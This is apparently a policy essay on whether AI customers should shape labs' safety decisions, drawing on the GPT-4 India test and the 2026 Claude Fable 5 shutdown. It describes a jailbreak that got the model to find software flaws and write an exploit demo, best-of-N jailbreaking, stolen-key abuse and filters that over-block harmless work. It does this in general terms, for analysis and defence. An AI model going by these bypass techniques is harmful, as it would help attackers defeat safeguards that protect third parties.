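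Bing users in India did not know they were testing an unreleased model. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing that it had tested its chatbot there, or what it might have learned from users' feedback. Microsoft's 2023 paper presents Bing's chatbot as an example of careful practice, with many rounds of testing before a limited preview, and its description of the safety board omits the India test.

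### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

The test came up again in May 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California, where Elon Musk was suing OpenAI and Altman, arguing that they had abandoned the company's charitable mission. Musk had also founded a competing lab, xAI, which gave him another reason to want OpenAI's safety record to look bad.

Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after it disbanded the team that worked on its readiness for more advanced AI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board evaluated it. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people could trust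 others to follow.

I would put the same point more strongly than Campbell did, if anything:

 a review is meant to establish whether a model is dangerous, so a company cannot sensibly skip it on the grounds that the model is harmless.

Mowshowitz thinks the stakes were higher. Bing's chatbot, internally named Sydney, became notorious for its strange conversations, and later models may have learned from text about it. In his view, the deployment "plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs". That seems a weak objection to the India test in particular, because the worldwide launch in early 2023 must have produced far more of that text, and Microsoft says that launch did have approval.

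OpenAI's lawyers did not get Campbell to withdraw the account of India, at least in TechCrunch's report. Campbell did acknowledge to them that OpenAI probably needed a lot of funding to reach its goals, and that in Campbell's "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than xAI's. OpenAI had responded to Roose's 2024 article with a general statement that it was proud of its safety record.

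The jury also saw video testimony from Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. She said the directors could not trust the information they were getting, and so could not be confident of making informed decisions. TechCrunch lists the India test among the red flags that led to the dismissal, which lasted only a few days. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman had not told the directors that Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. Without that information, the directors could not respond to the breach, even though they were supposed to oversee the whole company.

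### Disputes over what the board had approved

Another dispute is easy to confuse with the India test. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later found that it had approved only one, according to the same summary of Hagey's reporting.

The second dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had claimed the legal department saw no need for a new model to go through the safety board. Techyes (2026) reports that when asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel. In a summary, Mowshowitz identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and says the head lawyer denied giving that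 advice. Murati also described these criticisms of Altman as "completely management related".

Whether GPT-4 Turbo eventually got a review is less clear. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman released it without one. Mowshowitz thinks skipping the review would have been defensible in itself, but objects to the false claim about the lawyers. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that, assuming Molo's version was true, directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to the Piedmont Exedra.

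### Whether the board still exists

The companies' descriptions don't establish whether the joint board still exists. In 2023, Microsoft expected the joint process to "evolve over time". In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described oversight of its releases by two bodies of its own, the Safety Advisory Group and the directors' Safety and Security Committee. The joint board may have closed by then, but OpenAI could equally have kept it alongside them. The companies also restructured Microsoft's stake in OpenAI in 2025, but that doesn't establish whether the board continued. The board is therefore better evidence of how joint review worked in 2022 and 2023 than of any right that Microsoft has now.

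### Reviewing a model and shipping it

The India test makes it hard to argue that a seat on a review body will make a deployer wait for the review. Microsoft had a product to launch and presumably had a copy of the early model on its own servers, in which case its engineers could start the test without OpenAI's help. The later approval is not very reassuring either, because the reviewers had to decide whether to object to something a major investor had already done. Reviewers who see a model before launch can ask for changes when a delay is less disruptive.

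If Murati's testimony is right, OpenAI's own chief executive gave a false reason for bypassing the joint board. A purely internal committee could have been bypassed in the same way, so the board's problems can't be blamed entirely on including a customer.

One breach also can't establish how well the completed reviews worked. Suppose the board should have reviewed ten releases and Microsoft skipped one review. The board might have demanded changes to six of the other nine releases, or it might have approved all nine without comment. Outsiders would probably hear much the same story in both cases, because unhappy employees might tell a journalist about a skipped review, while records of problems that the companies fix before launch stay confidential.

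There is a little evidence on each side. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety protocols, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. That is a former insider's impression, and a review can improve a model's safeguards without delaying the model. If Toner was right that only one of the three enhancements had approval, the board had not agreed to everything. It may have rejected the other two or not yet considered them. The artefacts would help settle the matter, especially if they record what the reviewers asked for and what the companies changed.

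The danger of a board member releasing a model early also depends on whether that member has a copy of it. A cloud host may have the model on its servers, but the hospital software firm only sends requests to the model and can't deploy one that nobody has made available. If the firm had a seat on a board like this one, it could still vote for a hasty release to get the new features, but it couldn't release the model by itself after losing the vote.

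## Claude Fable 5 and its customers, June to August 2026

Anthropic had no equivalent of the joint safety board when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Over the next two months, customers complained about the model's safeguards, found a weakness in them, lobbied the government and helped draft an industry standard. They did all of this informally, since none had a right to take part.

Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model that day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's trusted-access scheme for cyber defence. Fable 5 was for everyone else and had the strictest filters Anthropic had used. The filters blocked almost all questions about biology and many about computer security. The system passed blocked requests to an older, weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. A doctor who asked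 the hospital firm's software about an infection would probably have got the older model's answer.

Anthropic expected to block many requests wrongly and accepted this so that it could launch earlier. It estimated that refining the biology filter first would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

### The hidden downgrade

The first complaints were about how Fable 5 handled requests for help with AI research. When a user asked for help with advanced AI development, the model could hand the request to a weaker one without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this, but in a 319-page safety document. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that AI researchers and other users soon complained about it online. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a lab worried about self-improving AI should stop using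 its own best model for AI research and let everyone else have it.

Anthropic partly gave way the day after launch. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers who connect their own software to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. But Anthropic kept the restriction itself. It pointed out that its terms already banned customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, and said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States, for example by optimising their chips.

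So the critics won only information, the lowest form of voice. That is still useful, because a developer who gets a bad answer and doesn't know that a weaker model wrote it may spend days looking for the fault in their own code. It was also easy for Anthropic to grant, which probably explains why the company acted quickly. Howard's proposal would have been much harder for the company to accept, and some of the people who wanted the restriction lifted were presumably building rival systems.

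### Amazon's report

Amazon, one of Anthropic's cloud hosts, has invested at least $13 billion in the company. Within days of the launch, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to point out security flaws in software when the filter should have stopped it. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that the hacking abilities of all the labs' frontier models were a concern.

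Other reports complicate that account, in which the escalation was almost an accident. Fortune (2026) had noted a few days earlier that it was unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios did not name them, so they could have been customers, competitors or both.

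Sources also disagree about how Anthropic responded. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), someone familiar with the administration's thinking claimed that the company had initially dismissed the problem and refused to act, while a source close to Anthropic denied any refusal. An official described hours of talks early on Friday in which the administration tried to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side remembers a 1 p.m. call that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat.

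The Commerce Department's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, notes (2026) that the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

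#### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, called the jailbreak narrow and said the software flaws Anthropic had seen were minor and already known. After more testing, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

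Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it, so a filter can't easily separate the two kinds of request. Anthropic therefore has its filters block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". A jailbreak can bypass the filters within this margin without unlocking anything dangerous, and Anthropic says Amazon's did only that. Administration officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous abilities.

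They had some reason to worry, since a trick that gets past the filter on an easy request might also work on a harder one. But Anthropic said that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. The published evidence favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic or from people it had briefed.

Amazon's report was only one cause of the shutdown. The government and Anthropic already disagreed about a Pentagon contract and about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations and Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

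#### Amazon as a reporter of problems

Amazon did much of what one would want from a large customer. It had researchers who could test the model properly, and it went to the lab first. As an investor, it stood to lose from a shutdown, which makes bad faith less likely, although it also develops its own models. In its public statement, Amazon described itself as a cloud provider whose advice governments often seek, so it may not have thought it was acting as a customer.

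The report mattered so much because it came from Amazon. If the hospital firm had found the same jailbreak, it could have written to Anthropic and waited. Even specialists struggle to get a commitment out of the labs. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that labs listen to FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many labs before release, but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

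A formal channel might have helped Anthropic as well as Amazon. If Anthropic had been required to reply to Amazon in writing within 48 hours, and to give reasons if it thought the finding was minor, officials could have read the reply before issuing an ultimatum. The argument over whether Anthropic refused to act would also not rest on anonymous sources. A formal channel would not have stopped Jassy from mentioning the jailbreak to the White House.

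The outcome also gives other customers a reason to keep quiet about flaws, since they may now expect that they and all other users will lose the product if they report one. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched", while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

### The security executives' letter

Anthropic's other models stayed online, so the hospital firm could have gone back to Opus 4.8. Companies that had begun security work with Mythos had no equivalent. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of frontier AI, and that the restriction shortened that time. Gloster also pointed out that many technology companies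 depend on engineers who aren't US citizens, so a ban by nationality could split their teams.

On 14 June, two days after the shutdown, a group led by Alex Stamos published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, now works at Corridor, a technology company. The signatories included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, the kind of companies that buy these models.

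They mainly argued that the government had mistaken a defensive ability for an offensive one. The jailbreak allowed secure code review, which programmers need, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all do the same. They also argued that delay was dangerous because defenders had to find and fix flaws quickly. Chinese models that anyone can download were only months behind the best American ones, and the Chinese government probably had better ones in private. They also wrote in the letter that Fable's safeguards were so aggressive that security specialists had joked about them on launch day.

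The letter also recommended how the government should regulate AI in future. According to SC Media and Defense One (2026), the signatories wanted rules based on scientific evidence and made through a democratic process, with input from industry and academia. They also wanted enforcement to be transparent and leave "appropriate time" to fix a problem, and restrictions to go no further than public safety requires. This was the closest anyone in the episode came to asking for a formal voice, but it would be a voice in the government's rules. It would not help a customer who objected to a filter that Anthropic had chosen on its own.

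#### Who signed

Reports give very different numbers of signatories because people kept signing the letter. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 on Sunday evening. Nusca's *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (2026) put the figure at more than 125 by Tuesday morning, and SC Media counted 126.

At least 26 of the 126 signatories reported by SC Media were current or former security chiefs, and 21 were chief executives. The others included founders, researchers and engineers. The signatories had considerable expertise, but they chose themselves, so the letter can't be read as a poll of Anthropic's customers. Many of them run or work for security companies, which have a commercial interest in access to the best tools. One was a principal engineer at Google, which sells a competing model, so that signature presumably reflects professional judgement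 more than commercial interest.

The letter had critics within the profession too. The security veteran Davi Ottenheimer accused some signatories of playing down Mythos's offensive abilities after presenting them as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, said the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders would still be unable to use Mythos because Glasswing was so exclusive.

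The signatories' argument contains a tension, because if other models can do what alarmed the government, defenders lose less when Fable 5 disappears. The signatories could reply that the jailbreak exposed only a routine ability, and that Fable 5 was better than its rivals at much of the other work defenders do. This is reasonable, but it needs evidence that Fable 5 was helping defenders substantially within its filters, and the model had been out for only three days.

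It is hard to tell how much the lobbying achieved. Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington on the day the letter came out, but by Tuesday their talks with the government had stalled and the controls were still in place. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, but by then it had obtained a stricter filter, which the signatories had not asked for.

### The return of Fable 5

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day, after an absence of nearly three weeks. Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer, though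 Anthropic promised to restore it there as quickly as possible. They would have included the hospital firm and many customers who had nothing to do with the dispute and had only chosen a different computing supplier.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that Anthropic, working closely with the government, had trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked that technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic conceded that it would also block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. When that happened, the user would see a notice and the request would go to Opus 4.8.

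Oddly, Anthropic accepted more wrong blocks to stop a technique that it believed gave attackers nothing new. The programmers affected would include many of the defenders for whom the letter had asked the government to restore the model. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who tested the old and new safeguards, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. If so, the new filter may have done more to end the standoff than to prevent attacks.

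Anthropic also promised designated government agencies earlier access to its most powerful future models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and notice of significant jailbreaks. It apologized to customers, who had lost a product overnight, for the disruption and thanked them for their patience. None of the new commitments entitled customers to a warning if a similar dispute threatened the next model.

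### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed completely about how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a common way to measure severity, and on 30 June it announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The company that had reported the jailbreak was therefore helping to write the standard for judging such reports.

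A first draft was out by 3 July, when Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, summarised it. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
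- **Breadth:** how many different attacks or targets the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scorer adds the four numbers to get a provisional level. That level may then be raised if it seems too low for the danger, for instance because no quick fix exists, but it may not be lowered. If the capability gain is zero, the scorer stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

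That shortcut would have decided the June dispute. If Anthropic was right that other models could do everything Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, the capability gain was zero and the finding was CJS-0. If officials were right that the jailbreak unlocked something new, the finding scored above zero and the other three measures applied. The scale reduces the disagreement, without removing it, to a question that people can test by giving other models the same task, which is better than arguing over the telephone with a 90-minute deadline.

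#### A moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

This makes sense for one jailbreak at a time, but whenever a lab releases a stronger model, it raises the baseline for all the others, so a jailbreak that would have been serious in the spring may count as trivial by the autumn. Anthropic's safety policy requires extra approval for a risk report that relies heavily on this kind of reasoning. The draft scale has no comparable check and doesn't name an outside body to do the scoring.

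#### Who could comment

Anthropic invited comments by email from academia, industry, civil society and government, so the hospital firm could have commented. This was the most open part of the episode, but Anthropic did not promise to answer comments or explain why it rejected them. On the scale set out earlier, it was consultation without a comply-or-explain duty.

The partners who worked on the draft were in a better position than those who sent an email. All three that Anthropic named are cloud hosts that also develop AI models, so they had reason to consider how the scale might one day be applied to their own products. They would be less likely to notice what it omits that matters to ordinary customers. The scale measures how dangerous a jailbreak is, and Anthropic plans to use it to decide how urgently to respond, but none of its four scores reflects how many harmless requests the fix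 would block. Those blocked requests were the main problem for customers in June. A hospital supplier on the drafting group might well have suggested recording their number beside the severity level, so that a lab would have to justify breaking thousands of debugging sessions to fix a CJS-0 jailbreak.

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It promised to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock and to take first steps against the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it had confirmed the severity. These promises partly answer Gleave's complaint about the lack of commitments, but Anthropic still decides whether and when to act on less severe jailbreaks.

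By November the project had apparently moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop the most advanced models. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match those in the July draft. Ferreira compares the system to CVSS, the standard security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. It makes sense for an industry body to develop a standard meant for several labs, but the move may limit who can help write it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google belong to the Forum because they build frontier models. A bank such as JPMorganChase could contribute to the July draft as a Glasswing partner, but it can't join the Forum just because it is a large customer.

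### The biology filter

No change helped doctors until 7 August, when Anthropic replaced the biology classifier that had blocked almost everything at launch. The company had first rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and risky research.

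In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the hospital firm's doctors had been getting 1,000 a week, the same reduction would leave about 150. Their reduction might be larger, because the new exceptions covered clinical tasks, symptoms and lab results.

The 85% figure measures fallbacks, so it doesn't show whether the filter now misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says it made two changes. It improved the classifier's ability to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, which can reduce wrong blocks without adding misses. It also moved the boundary so that the filter blocks fewer requests within the safety margin, which gives up some protection for convenience. Customers would welcome either change and could hardly tell them apart, but the difference matters a great deal to third parties.

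Anthropic says it launched Fable with a very broad filter so that it could release the model while it worked on a narrower one, which suggests that it would have made some revisions even without complaints. The company acknowledged in June that many users found the safeguards too broad, and their complaints may have sped up the revision or shown Anthropic which exceptions to write first. The outside experts may have included customers, though Anthropic didn't name them. If the hospital firm had spent the summer sending in examples of wrongly blocked questions, it would have had no right to learn whether anyone had used them.

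## What customers know about misuse, and what they cannot see

The hospital firm's examples of wrongly blocked questions could only help Anthropic if they told the company something it didn't already know. The most natural argument for giving customers a say takes this for granted. Deployers watch people use the model every day, so a lab that decides without them is missing something. The argument depends on four claims:

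1. Deployers see things that labs do not.
2. Those things matter for safety decisions.
3. Labs will not learn them unless customers have a formal right to be heard.
4. A reporting channel is not enough, so customers need a say in the decision itself.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

The classic source for this kind of argument is Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay about whether one central authority should plan an economy or many people should each plan a part of it. Hayek thought the answer depended on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people know. A central body of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but it would lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty.

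Hayek argued that a central authority can't get this kind of knowledge from statistics, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in ways that may matter. For example, a lab may learn that its filter blocked 1,000 biology questions last week, but that total could include both a doctor choosing an antibiotic in the middle of the night and a student curious about the same drug.

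So far this helps the customers' case, but Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", not give the shipper a seat on the planning board. He didn't expect good results from sending everyone's knowledge to a central board that then issues orders. Applied literally, that means the hospital should set its own filter. The essay also allows for making the decision with the knowledgeable person's "active coöperation", which sounds more like consultation.

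Hayek's argument also has a problem when applied to misuse. In his main example, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of people use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce. This works because each user pays for the tin they use. A hospital that loosens its own filter benefits from fewer wrong blocks, but strangers may be harmed by the misuse the filter misses, and the hospital sees no price that reflects that harm. Hayek's point about where knowledge is found still applies, but the case for leaving the decision to the hospital is much weaker.

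### What a deployer can see

The hospital firm knows who its end users are. Each has a staff login and a job title, and the hospital has checked the doctors' licences. The lab sees the text of a request and an API key, the secret code that identifies the customer's software. The firm also knows what is normal in its trade. A poisons unit asks about lethal doses every day, but the same questions would be alarming if they started coming from a billing office. Somebody at the hospital also knows whether the answer was right and whether the doctor acted on it.

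Labs often don't know what happens after someone misuses their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says the company loses sight of a covert influence campaign once it goes live. After that, its investigators rely on public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the same difficulty at OpenAI with a romance scam probably run from Cambodia. The scammers' own messages suggested that they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify either figure, and the victims and their banks would have known more than it did.

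Misusers occasionally tell the lab what they did, though a lab can't count on that. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired the rocket and came back to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed.

#### Stolen keys

Stolen API keys are probably the best example of misuse that a customer is better placed to recognise than a lab. Criminals search mobile apps, websites and public code for keys that customers have exposed by accident. A stolen key is worth money and lets an attacker run a model at the owner's expense. It also hides the attacker, because the lab attributes the activity to the key's owner. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, with software that mixed the attacker's requests into the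 owners' normal traffic.

If someone stole the hospital firm's key, the lab would see a medical software company suddenly probing websites for weaknesses. The lab might suspect a theft, or it might assume the company had hired security testers. If someone at the firm looked at the activity, the firm would know at once that it hadn't hired any. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, which suggests that the owner either didn't notice or didn't act quickly.

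Deployers can also see fraud that happens outside a lab's systems. According to Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. The update does not mention the attacker misusing a model. The bank could connect Mythos Preview to information about its customers that Anthropic would not otherwise have had.

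#### Who reports misuse

There is much less published evidence of customers detecting misuse of a model and telling the lab. Anthropic says it found seven of the nine influence operations in its September report through its own investigations, one through a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner and one through a tip from OpenAI. It didn't credit a customer with any of them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as the ways it identifies suspicious activity. Customers might count as intelligence partners, but the page doesn't mention them.

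This is weak evidence that customers have little to report. Most of the people behind the nine operations seem to have had their own accounts with Anthropic, so no deployer was in between to notice the misuse. A deployer that catches a user misusing its product may also close the account without telling anyone.

A bigger problem for the argument is that the customer is often not the person using the model. The doctor knows whether an answer was useful. The hospital knows some of what the doctor knows, the software firm knows less, and the cloud host that resells the model may know nothing. If the lab invited a customer to send a representative, the customer would probably send an executive or a security chief, who would have to ask the doctors and might not.

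Some customers are responsible for the misuse themselves. OpenAI banned an API customer as part of its action against the romance scam, and Anthropic traced one network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. A lab that listens to customers therefore needs a way to check what they tell it.

### Zero data retention

What a lab and its customer each know about misuse also depends on their contract. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers it approves for zero data retention can have their content left out of those logs, and in return they must make sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies. These customers then hold most of the evidence of misuse and share the job of policing it.

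Without logs, the lab can still run automated checks on each request as it arrives, but it can't compare that request with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. Suppose each version independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filter. After 300 attempts, the attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success. Logs would show 300 nearly identical requests from one account, which is obviously an attack, but a lab without them has to judge each request separately, and any that got through would have looked acceptable.

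This was why Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5, but customers had their own reasons to resist it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, relaying a September 2026 report by The Information, says that some companies had limited which models their employees could use and for which tasks because they feared that labs might train models on their intellectual property. Both labs say they don't do this by default for business customers.

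#### Who receives the alert

Both labs have since designed systems that look for patterns across requests without letting lab staff read customers' data. The systems differ in who learns of a problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content, for instance to appeal. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards send alerts directly to the customer's staff.

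Suppose one of these systems detects a hospital's long run of questions about toxins. OpenAI would learn that there had been, say, a severe biological alert. Under Anthropic's system, the customer's own staff would look first, and they could find out whether the questions came from the poisons unit or from a former employee's account.

These systems let deployers see even more that labs do not. That knowledge is a reason to give customers a voice, but a customer with a right to speak to the lab can still choose not to report something embarrassing. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention requiring customers to report back when they confirm that an alert was real. If this information matters for safety, the case for requiring customers to report serious misuse is at least as strong as the case for giving them a right to be heard.

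The arrangements are still changing. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the stricter rules, keeps 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. The temporary exemption covers eligible customers' internal business applications. The hospital firm sells its software to others, so it would probably need separate terms with Anthropic before it could offer the hospitals zero retention.

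OpenAI's promise has limits too. The company reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after notifying them in writing. Its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The written notice is a small example of a formal right to hear about a safety decision in advance, but it doesn't let customers contest the decision.

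### What only a lab can see

Labs can see patterns of misuse that span customers and accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, according to Anthropic. An Iranian attacker spread work on spyware and fake login pages across free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the attacker's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did worse when the attacker split the job into small pieces that looked like ordinary web development. A deployer that saw only one of those pieces would have no reason to suspect misuse.

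Customers also have a limited view of attacks on themselves. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using similar techniques each time. Each company could see at most its own incident, while somebody with a wider view could recognise a campaign. Labs don't see everything either, because attackers may use different companies' models for different parts of a job, as OpenAI notes. Tips between labs are therefore useful, and one led Anthropic to a Kenyan influence operation.

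Labs also have the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and know about models that nobody outside has used. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model as capable as Mythos Preview. An ordinary customer could not check that judgement, because it had never used the model and could hardly know from experience how well the safeguards would work.

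#### Sharing it with customers

Labs could tell customers more. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers report test results, incidents and "near misses" (harms that almost happened) to governments, other developers and independent experts, with the most commercially sensitive details going only to governments. Their list of recipients doesn't include customers as such. They also proposed that only developers that contribute information should receive any, and this reciprocity rule would be easy to extend to deployers. The hospital firm could report confirmed misuse and get back a summary of what the lab was seeing elsewhere. This would fit Hayek's view that the man on the spot also needs information about the wider system.

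But each additional recipient gives attackers another target. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. The attacker who went after 30 AI companies had earlier tricked one vendor's automated testing system into revealing its API keys. The attacker hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed. A lab might reasonably brief a dozen carefully chosen customers on an unreleased model's weaknesses, but briefing ten thousand would be reckless.

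### Why honest feedback is biased

The difference between what customers and labs see matters a great deal when customers give feedback on a filter. Suppose a million requests arrive and 100 of them are malicious. The filter stops 95 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.)

| What happens | Number of requests | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
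| Harmless request, answered | 989,901 | Nobody has a reason to |
| Harmless request, blocked | 9,999 | The user, at once |
| Malicious request, blocked | 95 | The attacker, and perhaps the lab |
| Malicious request, answered | 5 | The attacker, and perhaps a victim later |

Customers experience 9,999 wrong blocks. Nearly all of them cannot see the 95 malicious requests that the filter stopped, or most of the five it missed. If they checked blocked requests at random, they would find that about 99 in every 100 were harmless. The filter stops 95% of attacks, but customers could naturally conclude that it is useless.

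If the requests are divided equally among 100 customers, each customer has an average of 100 wrong blocks. The five misses affect at most five customers, so at least 95 have had none, and the others may not know about theirs. If the lab asks customers about the filter, nearly all will truthfully say that it often blocks requests it shouldn't and that they have never seen it let anything bad through.

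Customers would say much the same about a far worse filter. If it stopped only 50 of the malicious requests, ten times as many would get through, but there would still be 9,999 wrong blocks and most customers would still have seen no misses. Their complaints are therefore good evidence about wrong blocks but almost no evidence about misses.

People can have this bias without being selfish or dishonest. Whether customers would still want a looser filter if they could see everything is a separate question about their motives.

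The lab's view can be biased in the other direction. A team that blocks 95 requests may overstate its effect by claiming 95 averted harms, since some of the attackers would have failed anyway and others will have rephrased the request or gone to another model. The lab can't easily see any of this, particularly when it keeps no logs. It also escapes most of the harm from mistaken blocks, except when customers complain or leave.

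#### What a wrong block costs

So the lab needs information from both sides. In the example, the filter blocks about 105 harmless requests for every malicious one it stops. It is worth having if letting a malicious request through is, on average, more than 105 times as bad as a wrong block. If a wrong block wastes $2 of a doctor's time, the average malicious request would have to do more than about $210 of damage.

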